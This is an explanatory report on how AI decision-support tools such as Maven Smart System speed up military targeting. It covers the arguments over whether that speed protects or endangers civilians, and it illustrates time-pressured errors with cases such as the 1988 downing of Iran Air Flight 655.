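# AI decision support, the speed of military targeting, and the exposure of civilians

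## How a strike is decided and which steps AI shortens

A military AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers people information, possible targets or plans of attack, while a person formally decides what to do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Developers now train them on large amounts of data instead, and they can pick out a tank in a drone video, sort intercepted phone calls or draft a briefing. American, Israeli, Ukrainian and Russian forces have reportedly used AI to help find targets.

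Speed is much of the appeal of AI decision support. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American side of the 2026 war with Iran, said that AI tools had cut work of hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House. The two statements fit together easily only if AI sped up work other than the final decision, and judging whether it did requires knowing what the work consists of.

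### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compare autonomous weapons with decision-support systems by how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack that civilian unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it displays a false entry, which causes no harm until a person believes it and acts on it. The civilian's safety therefore depends heavily on whether that person is in a position to doubt the entry.

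Decision-support software varies in how much thinking it leaves to the analyst. Blanchard and Bruun list three functions, which one system may combine: describing what is there, predicting what may happen, and recommending what to do. An analyst still has most of the work to do when the software flags a suspicious truck, but less when it provides a ranked list of trucks to bomb.

The same hardware can sometimes count as either a support system or a weapon, depending on how its crew sets it and what orders the crew has. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages on its own.

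### The targeting cycle

Armed forces organise strikes as a targeting cycle, a sequence of steps from setting aims and finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The details vary by country. The American version, described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, some of which can run at the same time. Suppose an enemy is firing rockets at a city and analysts suspect that the rockets are stored in a certain warehouse.

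The cycle begins when the joint force commander, who directs all the services in an operation, states what the operation should achieve (here, an end to the rocket fire). The commander also sets which targets come first, what the force may do to them, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf.

Target development comes next and takes much of the labour. Analysts study the rocket force as a system of launchers, crews, fuel, stores and roads, and ask which parts matter most and which an attack could disable. Someone then nominates the warehouse, which means proposing it for attack before the checks and approvals. Analysts build an electronic folder containing the intelligence on the warehouse and the points where a weapon should land. At this stage the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking whether the building is what the analysts think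 it is and whether it also has a civilian use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave vetting optional and advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies. This is a reasonable way to ration experts, but it means only buildings that somebody already has doubts about get the extra check. A board or similar body then validates the target by confirming that an attack would serve the commander's guidance and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites.

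In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapon, and how many, would do the intended damage, and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves, changes or rejects a prioritised list of targets, and the air, land and sea components assign forces to the approved targets. In the fifth, units plan and carry out the missions, and are supposed to confirm that each target is still where the plan places it and still worth attacking. In the sixth, assessment, analysts establish what the weapon hit, how well it worked, what else it damaged and whether to strike again.

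The process described so far is deliberate targeting, in which a force plans strikes in advance on targets it knows to exist. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or are confirmed during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a launcher that leaves a warehouse and will be gone in twenty minutes. Crews and staff then follow a compressed sequence of finding the object, fixing its position and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and getting approval, engaging, and assessing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standard of diligence in both kinds of targeting, but accept that analysts may know a dynamic target in less detail when the aircraft releases its weapon. For time-sensitive targets, the most urgent category, the joint force commander accepts a higher risk in advance, and staff do as much of the coordinating and deciding as they can before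 the target appears. Doctrine was therefore already reducing review time, the human working time available to check one proposed target before it is struck, well before militaries used language models in targeting.

### Estimating civilian harm and approving the strike

A collateral damage estimate forecasts the civilian harm a strike is likely to cause. Trained and certified staff produce one for each type of weapon they are considering against a target, using a standard method that can generate casualty figures. For the warehouse, the estimates might show that a large bomb would also bring down the apartment block next door but a smaller one would not.

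This kind of estimate assumes that the target has been correctly identified. If a building identified as a warehouse is in fact a shelter, a careful calculation of the blast radius will not reveal the mistake, and the people inside may not be counted. The estimate is also only as current as the information about who lives, works or has taken refuge nearby.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out approving a strike, or referring it to a higher authority, through a mechanical or numerical process alone. The joint force commander approves the list of targets or delegates that power. For fleeting targets, a lower command post with the best view of events can hold the authority. If the expected civilian harm exceeds the limits set for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The person deciding may therefore be the President with a briefing paper or a duty officer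 with a video feed, and they have very different amounts of time.

Whoever decides carries legal duties under international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war:

- Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians as such.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
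- Precautions in attack oblige those who plan or decide to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off a strike that turns out to be unlawful.
- Constant care is a standing duty to spare civilians throughout military operations, including all the preparation that comes before an attack.

Each of these requires judgement. "Excessive" has no unit of measurement, so a commander has to weigh dead civilians against something like a week without rocket fire, using what he or she knows at the time. "Feasible" depends on how long the force can wait. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common assumption that support software merely assists with such decisions. On their reading of the reports about Israel's systems, the software already takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating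 targets, and so can reduce or even exclude human involvement in legally significant choices. If they are right, examining only the final approval would miss judgements made earlier in the process.

### Maven Smart System, step by step

The best-documented American example is Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, the AI programme the Pentagon began in 2017. Google was an early partner and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor and built the platform. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains how the platform works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

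The platform starts by pulling data together. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had a version that drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen a good deal. The feeds can include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts from one terminal to another; the platform puts everything on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that 97 percent of the time used to go on gathering data and about 3 percent on analysing it. His figures are a rough recollection, not a measurement, but they suggest that the largest time saving is in data gathering.

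Computer vision models, which are trained to recognise objects, then search the images and video and draw a yellow box around each thing that might be a target. They can also count vehicles or people. Without such help, most of the material would go unseen. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. A human analyst is supposed to confirm or reject the label in each box. The models shorten the search, but whether they also shorten the confirmation step depends on how many boxes are waiting for review.

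From there a user can select a marked object and nominate it for targeting. The software lists and ranks the aircraft, missiles or guns that could reach it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, which shortens planning. These three criteria concern military efficiency, though CSIS notes that the same interface also shows where civilians live. The user then orders the strike from the same screen. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's version passes the target data and firing order to the artillery unit once a human approves, with no retyping. Afterwards the user watches the result through the same video and sensor feeds, which makes it faster to gather and sort evidence for the damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital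 and AI officer, said that the whole sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand.

CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up targeting decisions without loss of analytical rigour or quality of judgement. It cites output and staffing, mostly from the Army exercises discussed later, and how easily a user can check a label. This evidence supports the claim about speed, but showing that judgement does not suffer would also require data on how often users catch wrong labels and how long they look before clicking.

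### What language models add

Computer vision finds objects, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let a user ask questions about the collected material and get answers in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models, help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, and develop possible courses of action. Palantir's tools inside Maven also answer questions about documents that users upload and speed up the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies. The language model behind these functions has been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon moved to replace in 2026 after a dispute over the terms of its use.

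An unnamed official at the same agency estimated that language models increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the figure from Manson's book but gives no method for it, so it is better read as an insider's impression.

The kind of help AI gives matters more here than how much faster it makes the work. When AI draws a yellow box around a truck, an analyst can check it by looking at the truck. A paragraph stating that a group of trucks is preparing an attack combines many observations with an inference about intent, so checking it means going back through the observations. Summarising detections shortens analysis, and drafting courses of action shortens planning. Interpreting intent comes close to judging whether people may be attacked, because what they are about to do often determines the answer. Language models also introduce their own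 kind of error, because they produce likely sequences of words, which can be fluent but false.

### Seventy-two hours

For planned air strikes, the time each step takes is public. American air planners work on a 72-hour cycle that ends in an air tasking order, the document that assigns every aircraft its missions for one day. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through the cycle stage by stage and propose where AI could help. No single system of the kind they envision exists yet for this cycle, so the last column of the table describes potential savings. The labels for each kind of work follow the division between gathering, analysis, planning and judgement.

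| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Human work | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turning the commander's aims into direction for the air forces | Left out of the proposal as mainly strategic |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Developing, proposing and ranking targets | Data gathering and analysis |
| Choice of weapons | Within 48 to 18 | Matching weapons and aircraft to each target | Data gathering; experienced planners still choose |
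| Allocation | Within 48 to 18 | Sharing out aircraft, crews and tankers among all missions | Planning: a first schedule in minutes, a few hours with review |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Setting call signs, radio frequencies, routes and refuelling | Planning: close to the push of a button, then review |
| Execution | Flying day | Flying the missions and adapting to events | Left out; existing tools already help |
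| Assessment | During and after | Working out what the strikes achieved | Analysis of reports and images |

AI shortens almost entirely clerical and scheduling work, and some of these changes would protect civilians. Planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If planners move a building from the target list to the no-strike list but one headquarters still uses the old copy, aircraft may bomb a place that the force already knows is protected. A single shared record would prevent that error.

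Yet the slow cycle also gave people time to correct a target folder, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. Planners normally close the target list 36 hours before the flying day, which infuriated General Tommy Franks when he commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq and wanted new priorities struck sooner. A force that shortens the cycle has to decide whether to add time for corrections elsewhere.

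### Ukraine

Ukraine may be where AI sorts the most battlefield video. Its deputy defence minister said in 2025, according to Chatham House, that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front line each month, identifies targets and puts them on a map. That is well over 1,500 streams a day, far more than people could watch closely while also fighting a war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count Ukraine's Delta system among the AI decision-support systems now in use. Wood and colleagues report that the American company Clearview AI offered Ukraine its facial-recognition software, which the company says draws on two billion pictures from Russian social media. It is unclear how reliable that software is. The minister's figure measures only the volume of video, not how many marked targets prove to be wrong or who checks them. Along a front line with few civilians left, a wrongly marked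 target may do less harm than in a crowded city.

### Where the saved time goes

By Cukor's percentages, an analyst who took 100 hours to prepare one target would spend 97 of them collecting data and three thinking about it. Suppose software cut the collecting to almost nothing. The analyst could then spend all 100 hours thinking about that one target, or three hours on each of 33 targets. The software does not determine which of these a commander chooses. Real savings would be smaller, but the commander would face the same choice.

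If the force chooses the 33 targets, each still gets three hours from the analyst. But the nominations then go to the board that validates targets, the lawyers, the staff who estimate civilian harm and the officer who approves, and the software has not shortened their work in the same proportion. Unless their number grows too, each of them has about a thirty-third of the former time per target. Each target can therefore get less human judgement even if no machine takes over the decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, also warn that leaders impressed by quick software may underestimate how many people and how much time the judgement calls still need.

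The software also selects the evidence those people see. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, and this report later covers experiments on how far it affects soldiers and officers. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm, uses an openly fictional story to show how the bias might look in practice. An algorithm gives a man a score of seven out of ten for membership of an enemy army. The analyst on duty has three minutes to review the reasons, which include machine-translated posts in a dialect the analyst cannot read and phone calls to people on the enemy's side. The analyst reads some of the file, skips the rest and confirms the score, which meets the procedure's requirement that a human make the decision.

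## Arguments over whether faster targeting protects or endangers civilians

Officials, lawyers and researchers disagree about whether armed forces will use the time AI saves to study each target more closely or to process more targets, and about how much that choice affects civilians. Some expect the software to give people more time for the checks that protect civilians, while others expect it to weaken those checks. Some critics worry less about mistakes than about the number of strikes, and some scholars think software matters little compared with commanders' orders.

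### More time and better information

US Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, defends its use of AI as a division of labour. In *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026), a Bloomberg report, he says that AI does the first screening of incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on "higher-level analysis and verification". CSIS's claim that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of judgement relies on the same division. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, defend Israel's systems similarly. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they call the software's part in targeting "very preliminary" because lawyers and senior intelligence officers examine its proposals afterwards and sometimes reject them.

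This argument is serious if analysts do spend most of their day collecting data. If AI took over that work, they would have more attention left for asking who lives in the building, and civilians could benefit without the force slowing down.

AI could also look for the civilians themselves. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, drew on analysis of several thousand real incidents of civilian harm. They asked how the harm came about and which existing techniques might have prevented it, and suggested starting with four uses:

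- Software could watch the area around a target and alert the crew when more people appear. Crews tend to fixate on the target and miss passers-by.
- It could compare new images with those behind the collateral damage estimate. Extra cars outside a building may mean extra people inside.
- It could warn a crew that the vehicle it is following is no longer the one it started with, because a civilian car has taken the suspect's place on the screen.
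- It could recognise protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. Australian forces have already tried this in field experiments.

More time alone would not prevent these errors, because a crew can watch a truck for an hour and still not notice a child walking up to it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always consults the no-strike list, and customers can add more recent sources, such as phone locations or photographs from aid groups. Customers also choose the size of the circle and how many times to run the check, so a force in a hurry could choose a small circle and a single check. Palantir demonstrated the tool to the magazine, but a demonstration does not show how it performs in a war.

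Delays in targeting can also lead to deaths. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that some targets in Syria took more than 45 days to approve in 2015. The rules for certain targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed, and faster vetting might have established that sooner. He also recalled that restrictive rules made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people died as a result. Nobody knows the number, but a fair comparison of faster and slower targeting has to include those deaths.

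The main reason for doubt comes from Lewis and Ilachinski themselves, who saw no armed forces seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Militaries bought precision-guided bombs to hit targets more effectively, and a precise bomb does not protect a family whom analysts have mistaken for fighters. The CNA study is therefore good evidence of what AI could do for civilians, but much weaker evidence of how armed forces will use it.

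### Less checking at every step

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has made the most detailed argument against speeding up military operations. Its military adviser Ruben Stewart and legal adviser Georgia Hinds accept that AI could help commanders make better decisions by collecting more information about civilians. But they dispute the claim that saving time on the early steps leaves more time at the end for tactical patience, which means delaying an attack to learn more or to wait for civilians to leave. They argue that people need time throughout the process to see more, understand more and develop more options.

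Militaries need time to establish what they call pattern of life, the record of who lives and works around a place and when they come and go. Observing a week of these movements takes a week, even with faster computers. Old footage is a poor substitute when a city has just changed, as Kabul had in August 2021, when an American drone strike there killed ten civilians.

Understanding takes time because people learn about a situation by working on it. An officer who spends a day assembling the file on a warehouse may remember that one informant mentioned families sleeping there, while an officer who receives a finished summary may never learn of it. Stewart and Hinds add that when each layer of software builds on the last, a small error in the first can grow, and the person reading the final result may find the error almost impossible to trace.

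A few more hours before a strike may allow an aircraft with a smaller bomb to arrive, or give the commander time to issue a warning or decide against using force. Civilians can use the same hours to take shelter, fetch food and water, or leave.

Supporters of AI have a partial answer on pattern of life. Lewis and Ilachinski list it among the things AI could help to develop, and software that watches video could observe fifty houses for a week without occupying fifty analysts, though the force would still have to wait the week. The point about understanding is harder to answer. Analysts lose nothing when software takes over data gathering if the work was pure drudgery, but they lose some of their knowledge of a target if gathering the data was also how they got to know it. Cukor's figure of 97 percent does not show which is the case.

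Legal scholars Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, warn that the speed and volume of AI-supported targeting may make human judgement "de facto, meaningless" even where a person formally approves strikes. They expect haste to worsen automation bias, and long target lists to produce more strikes through action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better.

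*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes how AI decision support could affect particular steps in targeting. Target lists may grow so long that staff skip validation. If software forecasts five civilian deaths, a commander's estimate may stay close to five even after new information points to a much higher number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Commanders who habitually follow the software's recommendations may also lose the skill to assess proportionality for themselves.

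Much of the argument that faster targeting endangers civilians depends on the prediction that reviewers will believe whatever the software shows them. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal scholars often assume this automation bias without evidence. People may instead distrust machines when the stakes are high, and he and two colleagues found no automation bias in an experiment. His objection weakens the prediction, but even a sceptical reviewer cannot properly check a target in ten minutes if the check takes an hour.

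### How human review becomes the bottleneck

Pressure to shorten review can grow even if nobody wants careless work. In a hypothetical case, staff need 20 hours to gather the material on a target and one hour to review it. Review takes less than 5 percent of the total, and halving it would save half an hour out of 21 hours. If software cuts the gathering to six minutes, review takes about 91 percent of the remaining time, and halving it would make the whole process almost twice as fast. An officer ordered to speed up would then find little time to save except in review.

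Several observers of the 2026 war with Iran described pressure to move quickly. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worried that there was less time for reflection and that human approval could become a formality. Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, told The National the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) adds that political leaders may also demand large numbers of targets in a short time. These are expert opinions, given without measurements of how long anyone spent on a target.

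The Pentagon's AI strategy gives some support to the worry that faster targeting endangers civilians. Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella, writing in Channel NewsAsia's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, quote its instruction to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The passage concerns military AI in general, but staff working under such a strategy would have reason to think their superiors prefer more targets to longer reviews.

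A simple formula gives the average time available:

Review time per target = reviewers × hours ÷ targets

Suppose 20 reviewers work an 8-hour shift, which gives them 9,600 minutes in total. They can spend 96 minutes on each of 100 targets, but only 9.6 minutes on each of 1,000. If a lawyer, a specialist in civilian harm and an approving officer must split those 9.6 minutes equally, each has 3.2 minutes per target. The force would need 200 reviewers to spend 96 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets.

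The formula also helps interpret figures that may sound more alarming than they are. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds across the force. Twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision, and a thousand people would have an hour. Not every tactical decision is a decision to strike, either.

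Average review time per target is an incomplete measure of how carefully a force checks its targets. An isolated radar station needs less checking than a flat in a crowded street, and good software can make each minute of review more useful by putting the evidence in one place. A force may also have reviewed its targets over months of peace, in which case dividing one day's reviewer hours by that day's strikes greatly understates the time spent on each. Staffing can change too, because a force could hire more reviewers or use AI to reduce its staff. CSIS praises an Army targeting cell of about 20 people for matching the performance of one with more than 2,000. The effect of such a reduction on civilians depends on how many of the people no longer needed used to check targets.

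### When every strike is lawful

The arguments about checking all concern mistakes, but Shereshevsky raises a problem that would remain even if the software were accurate and the reviewers careful. International humanitarian law does not require a force to attack every lawful target, and armies leave many alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and strike them all.

AI weakens the limit that slow target-finding places on attacks. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that this erodes restraint by bringing what armies do closer to the most that the law allows. The danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other and have few other reasons to hold back.

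The rule on proportionality does little to stop total civilian deaths from growing, because commanders apply it to each strike separately. If each of a thousand strikes is expected to kill two bystanders, and each is important enough for the commander to judge those deaths acceptable, every strike may be lawful even though together they would kill about two thousand bystanders.

Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without AI. They might still strike as widely as their staff could manage. An army with too few precise targets may also shell a whole district, so a longer list of exact addresses could be better for the people living there.

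Much also depends on whether the force is short of weapons or targets. If it has enough bombs and aircraft for 200 strikes a day but can find only 50 targets, software that finds 1,000 targets could quadruple its strikes. If it already has 200 good targets, the same software cannot add any strikes that day, though it may help the commander choose better targets. Shereshevsky's worry therefore applies most to an army with plenty of weapons and too few targets.

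### Commanders and their rules

Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, thinks much of the debate overstates the role of software. In an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026), he argues that the success of decision-support systems depends mainly on the organisations that use them. People were relying on misleading machines long before modern AI. During the Vietnam War, Vietnamese decoys often fooled Igloo White, an American system that used a central computer to direct air strikes. In Gaza, he thinks lax Israeli rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias.

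Lindsay's reasoning depends on a distinction between prediction and judgement. AI improves prediction, which here means using existing data to fill in missing information. Software might estimate that eight civilians are in a house with a target, but a person still has to decide whether killing the target is worth eight civilian lives, and whether to wait until the civilians leave. Lindsay therefore thinks better predictions make human judgement more important.

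People with very different sympathies agree that rules matter this much. Deptula says that policy limited strikes in the early Afghan campaign, not a lack of technology or intelligence. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Israel's reported decision to accept more civilian deaths per strike had added to the toll. According to the television station KTVZ, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions". Hegseth offered this as reassurance, but Lindsay sees it as a reason to examine the humans. A person's presence at the end of the process shows who is responsible, but it is little evidence of how well that person could judge.

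The case for blaming the rules is strong because the same software can lead to very different results. Two commanders given the same list of 100 buildings would run vastly different campaigns if one refused any strike expected to kill a civilian and the other accepted up to 15 civilian deaths per strike.

Even if the commander's rules are to blame for civilian deaths, the software's speed can still be a concern, because a permissive rule does more damage when a force has more targets to apply it to. Dorsey discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a higher authority. Because it is a number, staff can apply it quickly to a long list. A cut-off of 15 is already serious with 100 targets, and it exposes far more civilians with 10,000. Dorsey also cites a 2024 ICRC warning that algorithms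 trained on overly permissive rules would bring death to civilians "at greater speed and on a larger scale".

### What would have to be true for harm to fall

A second formula shows how these arguments fit together:

Expected harm = strikes × chance that a strike harms civilians × people harmed in each such strike

All the numbers in the table below are invented. They start from a slow campaign of 100 strikes in which one strike in ten harms four civilians.

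| Invented campaign | Strikes | Chance of harming civilians | People harmed each time | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow targeting | 100 | 10% | 4 | 40 |
| AI improves the checks, same number of strikes | 100 | 5% | 4 | 20 |
| Ten times the strikes, same care | 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 400 |
| Ten times the strikes, better checks | 1,000 | 5% | 4 | 200 |
| Ten times the strikes, hurried checks | 1,000 | 15% | 4 | 600 |
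| Ten times the strikes, looser rules | 1,000 | 10% | 8 | 800 |

Central Command's argument is convincing if the force resembles the second row. In the fourth row, a spokesman could truthfully say that AI has halved the average harm per strike, yet the force carries out ten times as many strikes and harms five times as many people as in the slow campaign. A tenfold rise in strikes increases total harm unless average harm per strike falls by at least 90%. That reduction would be hard to achieve through better information, though a force that starts with very poor information might manage it.

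The best reason to think faster targeting could protect civilians is that it might shorten the war. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that killing the enemy first should mean fewer civilian casualties overall. If a war takes 10,000 strikes to win, it lasts 100 days at 100 strikes a day and ten days at 1,000. The faster campaign uses the same number of strikes but spares civilians 90 days of hunger, shelling and displacement. This argument assumes that the enemy gives up after a certain amount of damage and that the attacker then stops. If the enemy fights on, or the attacker keeps adding targets, the faster force will have carried out more strikes by any given date.

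The terms of the formula also affect one another. A commander who strikes the most valuable targets first will reach less valuable ones as the list grows, so the military advantage gained per civilian death falls. More strikes leave less time to learn from each one, so a faulty database can cause the same error many times before anyone finds it. The formula leaves out deaths that a successful strike prevents, such as those from the rocket fire it stops.

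### Civilian exposure beyond the blast

The number of people harmed in each strike is also a narrow measure of how a fast campaign affects a population. Civilian exposure means the presence of civilians where an attack or its after-effects could harm them, whether or not they are hurt. Exposure can rise as the pace of strikes increases, even when every strike hits its intended target.

One reason faster targeting may endanger civilians is that it can leave less time between strikes. Families in a district struck ten times over ten weeks have time between strikes to bury their dead, find somewhere to stay and learn which roads are safe, but they have no such time if all ten strikes come in one night. People who flee the first strike may run towards the fourth, and ambulance crews have to choose between digging at one site and driving to the next while bombs are still falling. Warnings are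 also less useful when people have no time to act on them. The shelter, supplies and evacuation that Stewart and Hinds mention all depend on having time between strikes.

Some bombs fail to explode and can later kill people who come home to clear rubble or children who pick them up. If the failure rate stays the same, dropping ten times as many bombs leaves ten times as many unexploded, and clearing them may take years.

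A strike that cuts off essential services can harm people far from where the bomb hits. Suppose a hospital has two power lines. Planners considering a strike near the first may accept its loss because the second still works, while another team, planning a strike near the second that same afternoon, counts on the first. Each estimate is reasonable on its own, but together the strikes cut off the hospital's power. Repair crews who could restore one substation a week cannot keep up with five strikes a day. AI might help, and Spink suggests using it to model damage to civilian infrastructure more accurately. In the hospital example, the model would have to consider both strikes together.

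Surveillance exposes people before any strike. Software can start by assessing everyone, while an analyst working by hand usually starts with someone already under suspicion because of other evidence. Responsible Statecraft describes reports that Lavender, an Israeli system, scored every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone with a score can become a target if the data are wrong or a commander lowers the threshold.

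The number of civilians that software wrongly marks as fighters depends on whom it searches as well as on how accurate it is. In another invented example, a city has a million residents, of whom 10,000 are fighters, and the software correctly marks nine in ten fighters and wrongly marks one in a hundred civilians. If it searches the whole city, it marks 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than half of the people on its list are civilians. If it searches only 20,000 people whom analysts already suspect, including all 10,000 fighters, it marks the same 9,000 fighters but 100 civilians, with the same error rates. Reviewers have almost 19,000 names to check after the citywide search, compared with 9,100 after the narrower one, and each civilian they fail to remove from the list is put at risk, along with that person's family and neighbours.

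## Fatal errors under time pressure before AI targeting

Long before AI could propose targets, armed forces killed people because they misread fast-moving information. In a few cases, investigators could later compare sensor records with what people had believed, and ask whether more time would have changed the outcome. Two of the three cases below are extreme examples of time pressure because they come from air defence, where crews fire to protect themselves or others and have minutes at most. The third, a drone strike, followed hours of surveillance but went wrong in a similar way.

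### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Iran and Iraq were at war, and the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, American captains received clearer rules that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Shortly before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

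The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a powerful radar to computers and displays. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type. The crew relied partly on transponder codes, which an aircraft sends in reply to an electronic query.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official inquiry, had the ship's data tapes and could check the crew's testimony against them. The table follows the timeline in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times are in GMT and distances in nautical miles.

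| Time | Distance | What the system recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | An aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas with a code of the type airliners use | Marked it as unknown and assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet, same code | Saw a military code for a moment and announced an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 feet and climbing | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
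| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain held fire; two crew members later recalled seeing it descend |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet and climbing | The captain's air-defence adviser heard repeated reports of a descent |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet and climbing | Fired two missiles; several later recalled 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. The Vincennes had opened fire on them at 06:43, and one of its two guns then jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the control room. The captain, Will Rogers, considered the boats the more immediate danger and left the aircraft largely to his staff.

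Fogarty traced the F-14 report to a setting on one console. The sailor responsible for identification queried the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, then left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The military code he received could have come from an aircraft on the ground there, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The Aegis computers never linked that code to Flight 655. But the sailor announced the code over the ship's internal circuit, and a colleague added the label "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens, where others could see the label but not how weak the evidence for it was.

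The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. A sailor who kept the command group informed about aircraft reported that this one was descending, while his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes the data to fit what he expects. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the sailor read out the shrinking distance and others took it for altitude, or that he confused the two numbers. The crew's memories do not show which explanation is right. One remembered figure, 7,800 feet, matches the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when it was already falling into the sea.

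The display made these errors harder to catch. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and label, but not its altitude, so an officer had to look down at a small readout to check it. The captain's air-defence adviser did not look, and told investigators that he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members identified the aircraft as a regular pilgrim flight. The Sides' captain also judged it no threat, but his ship was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

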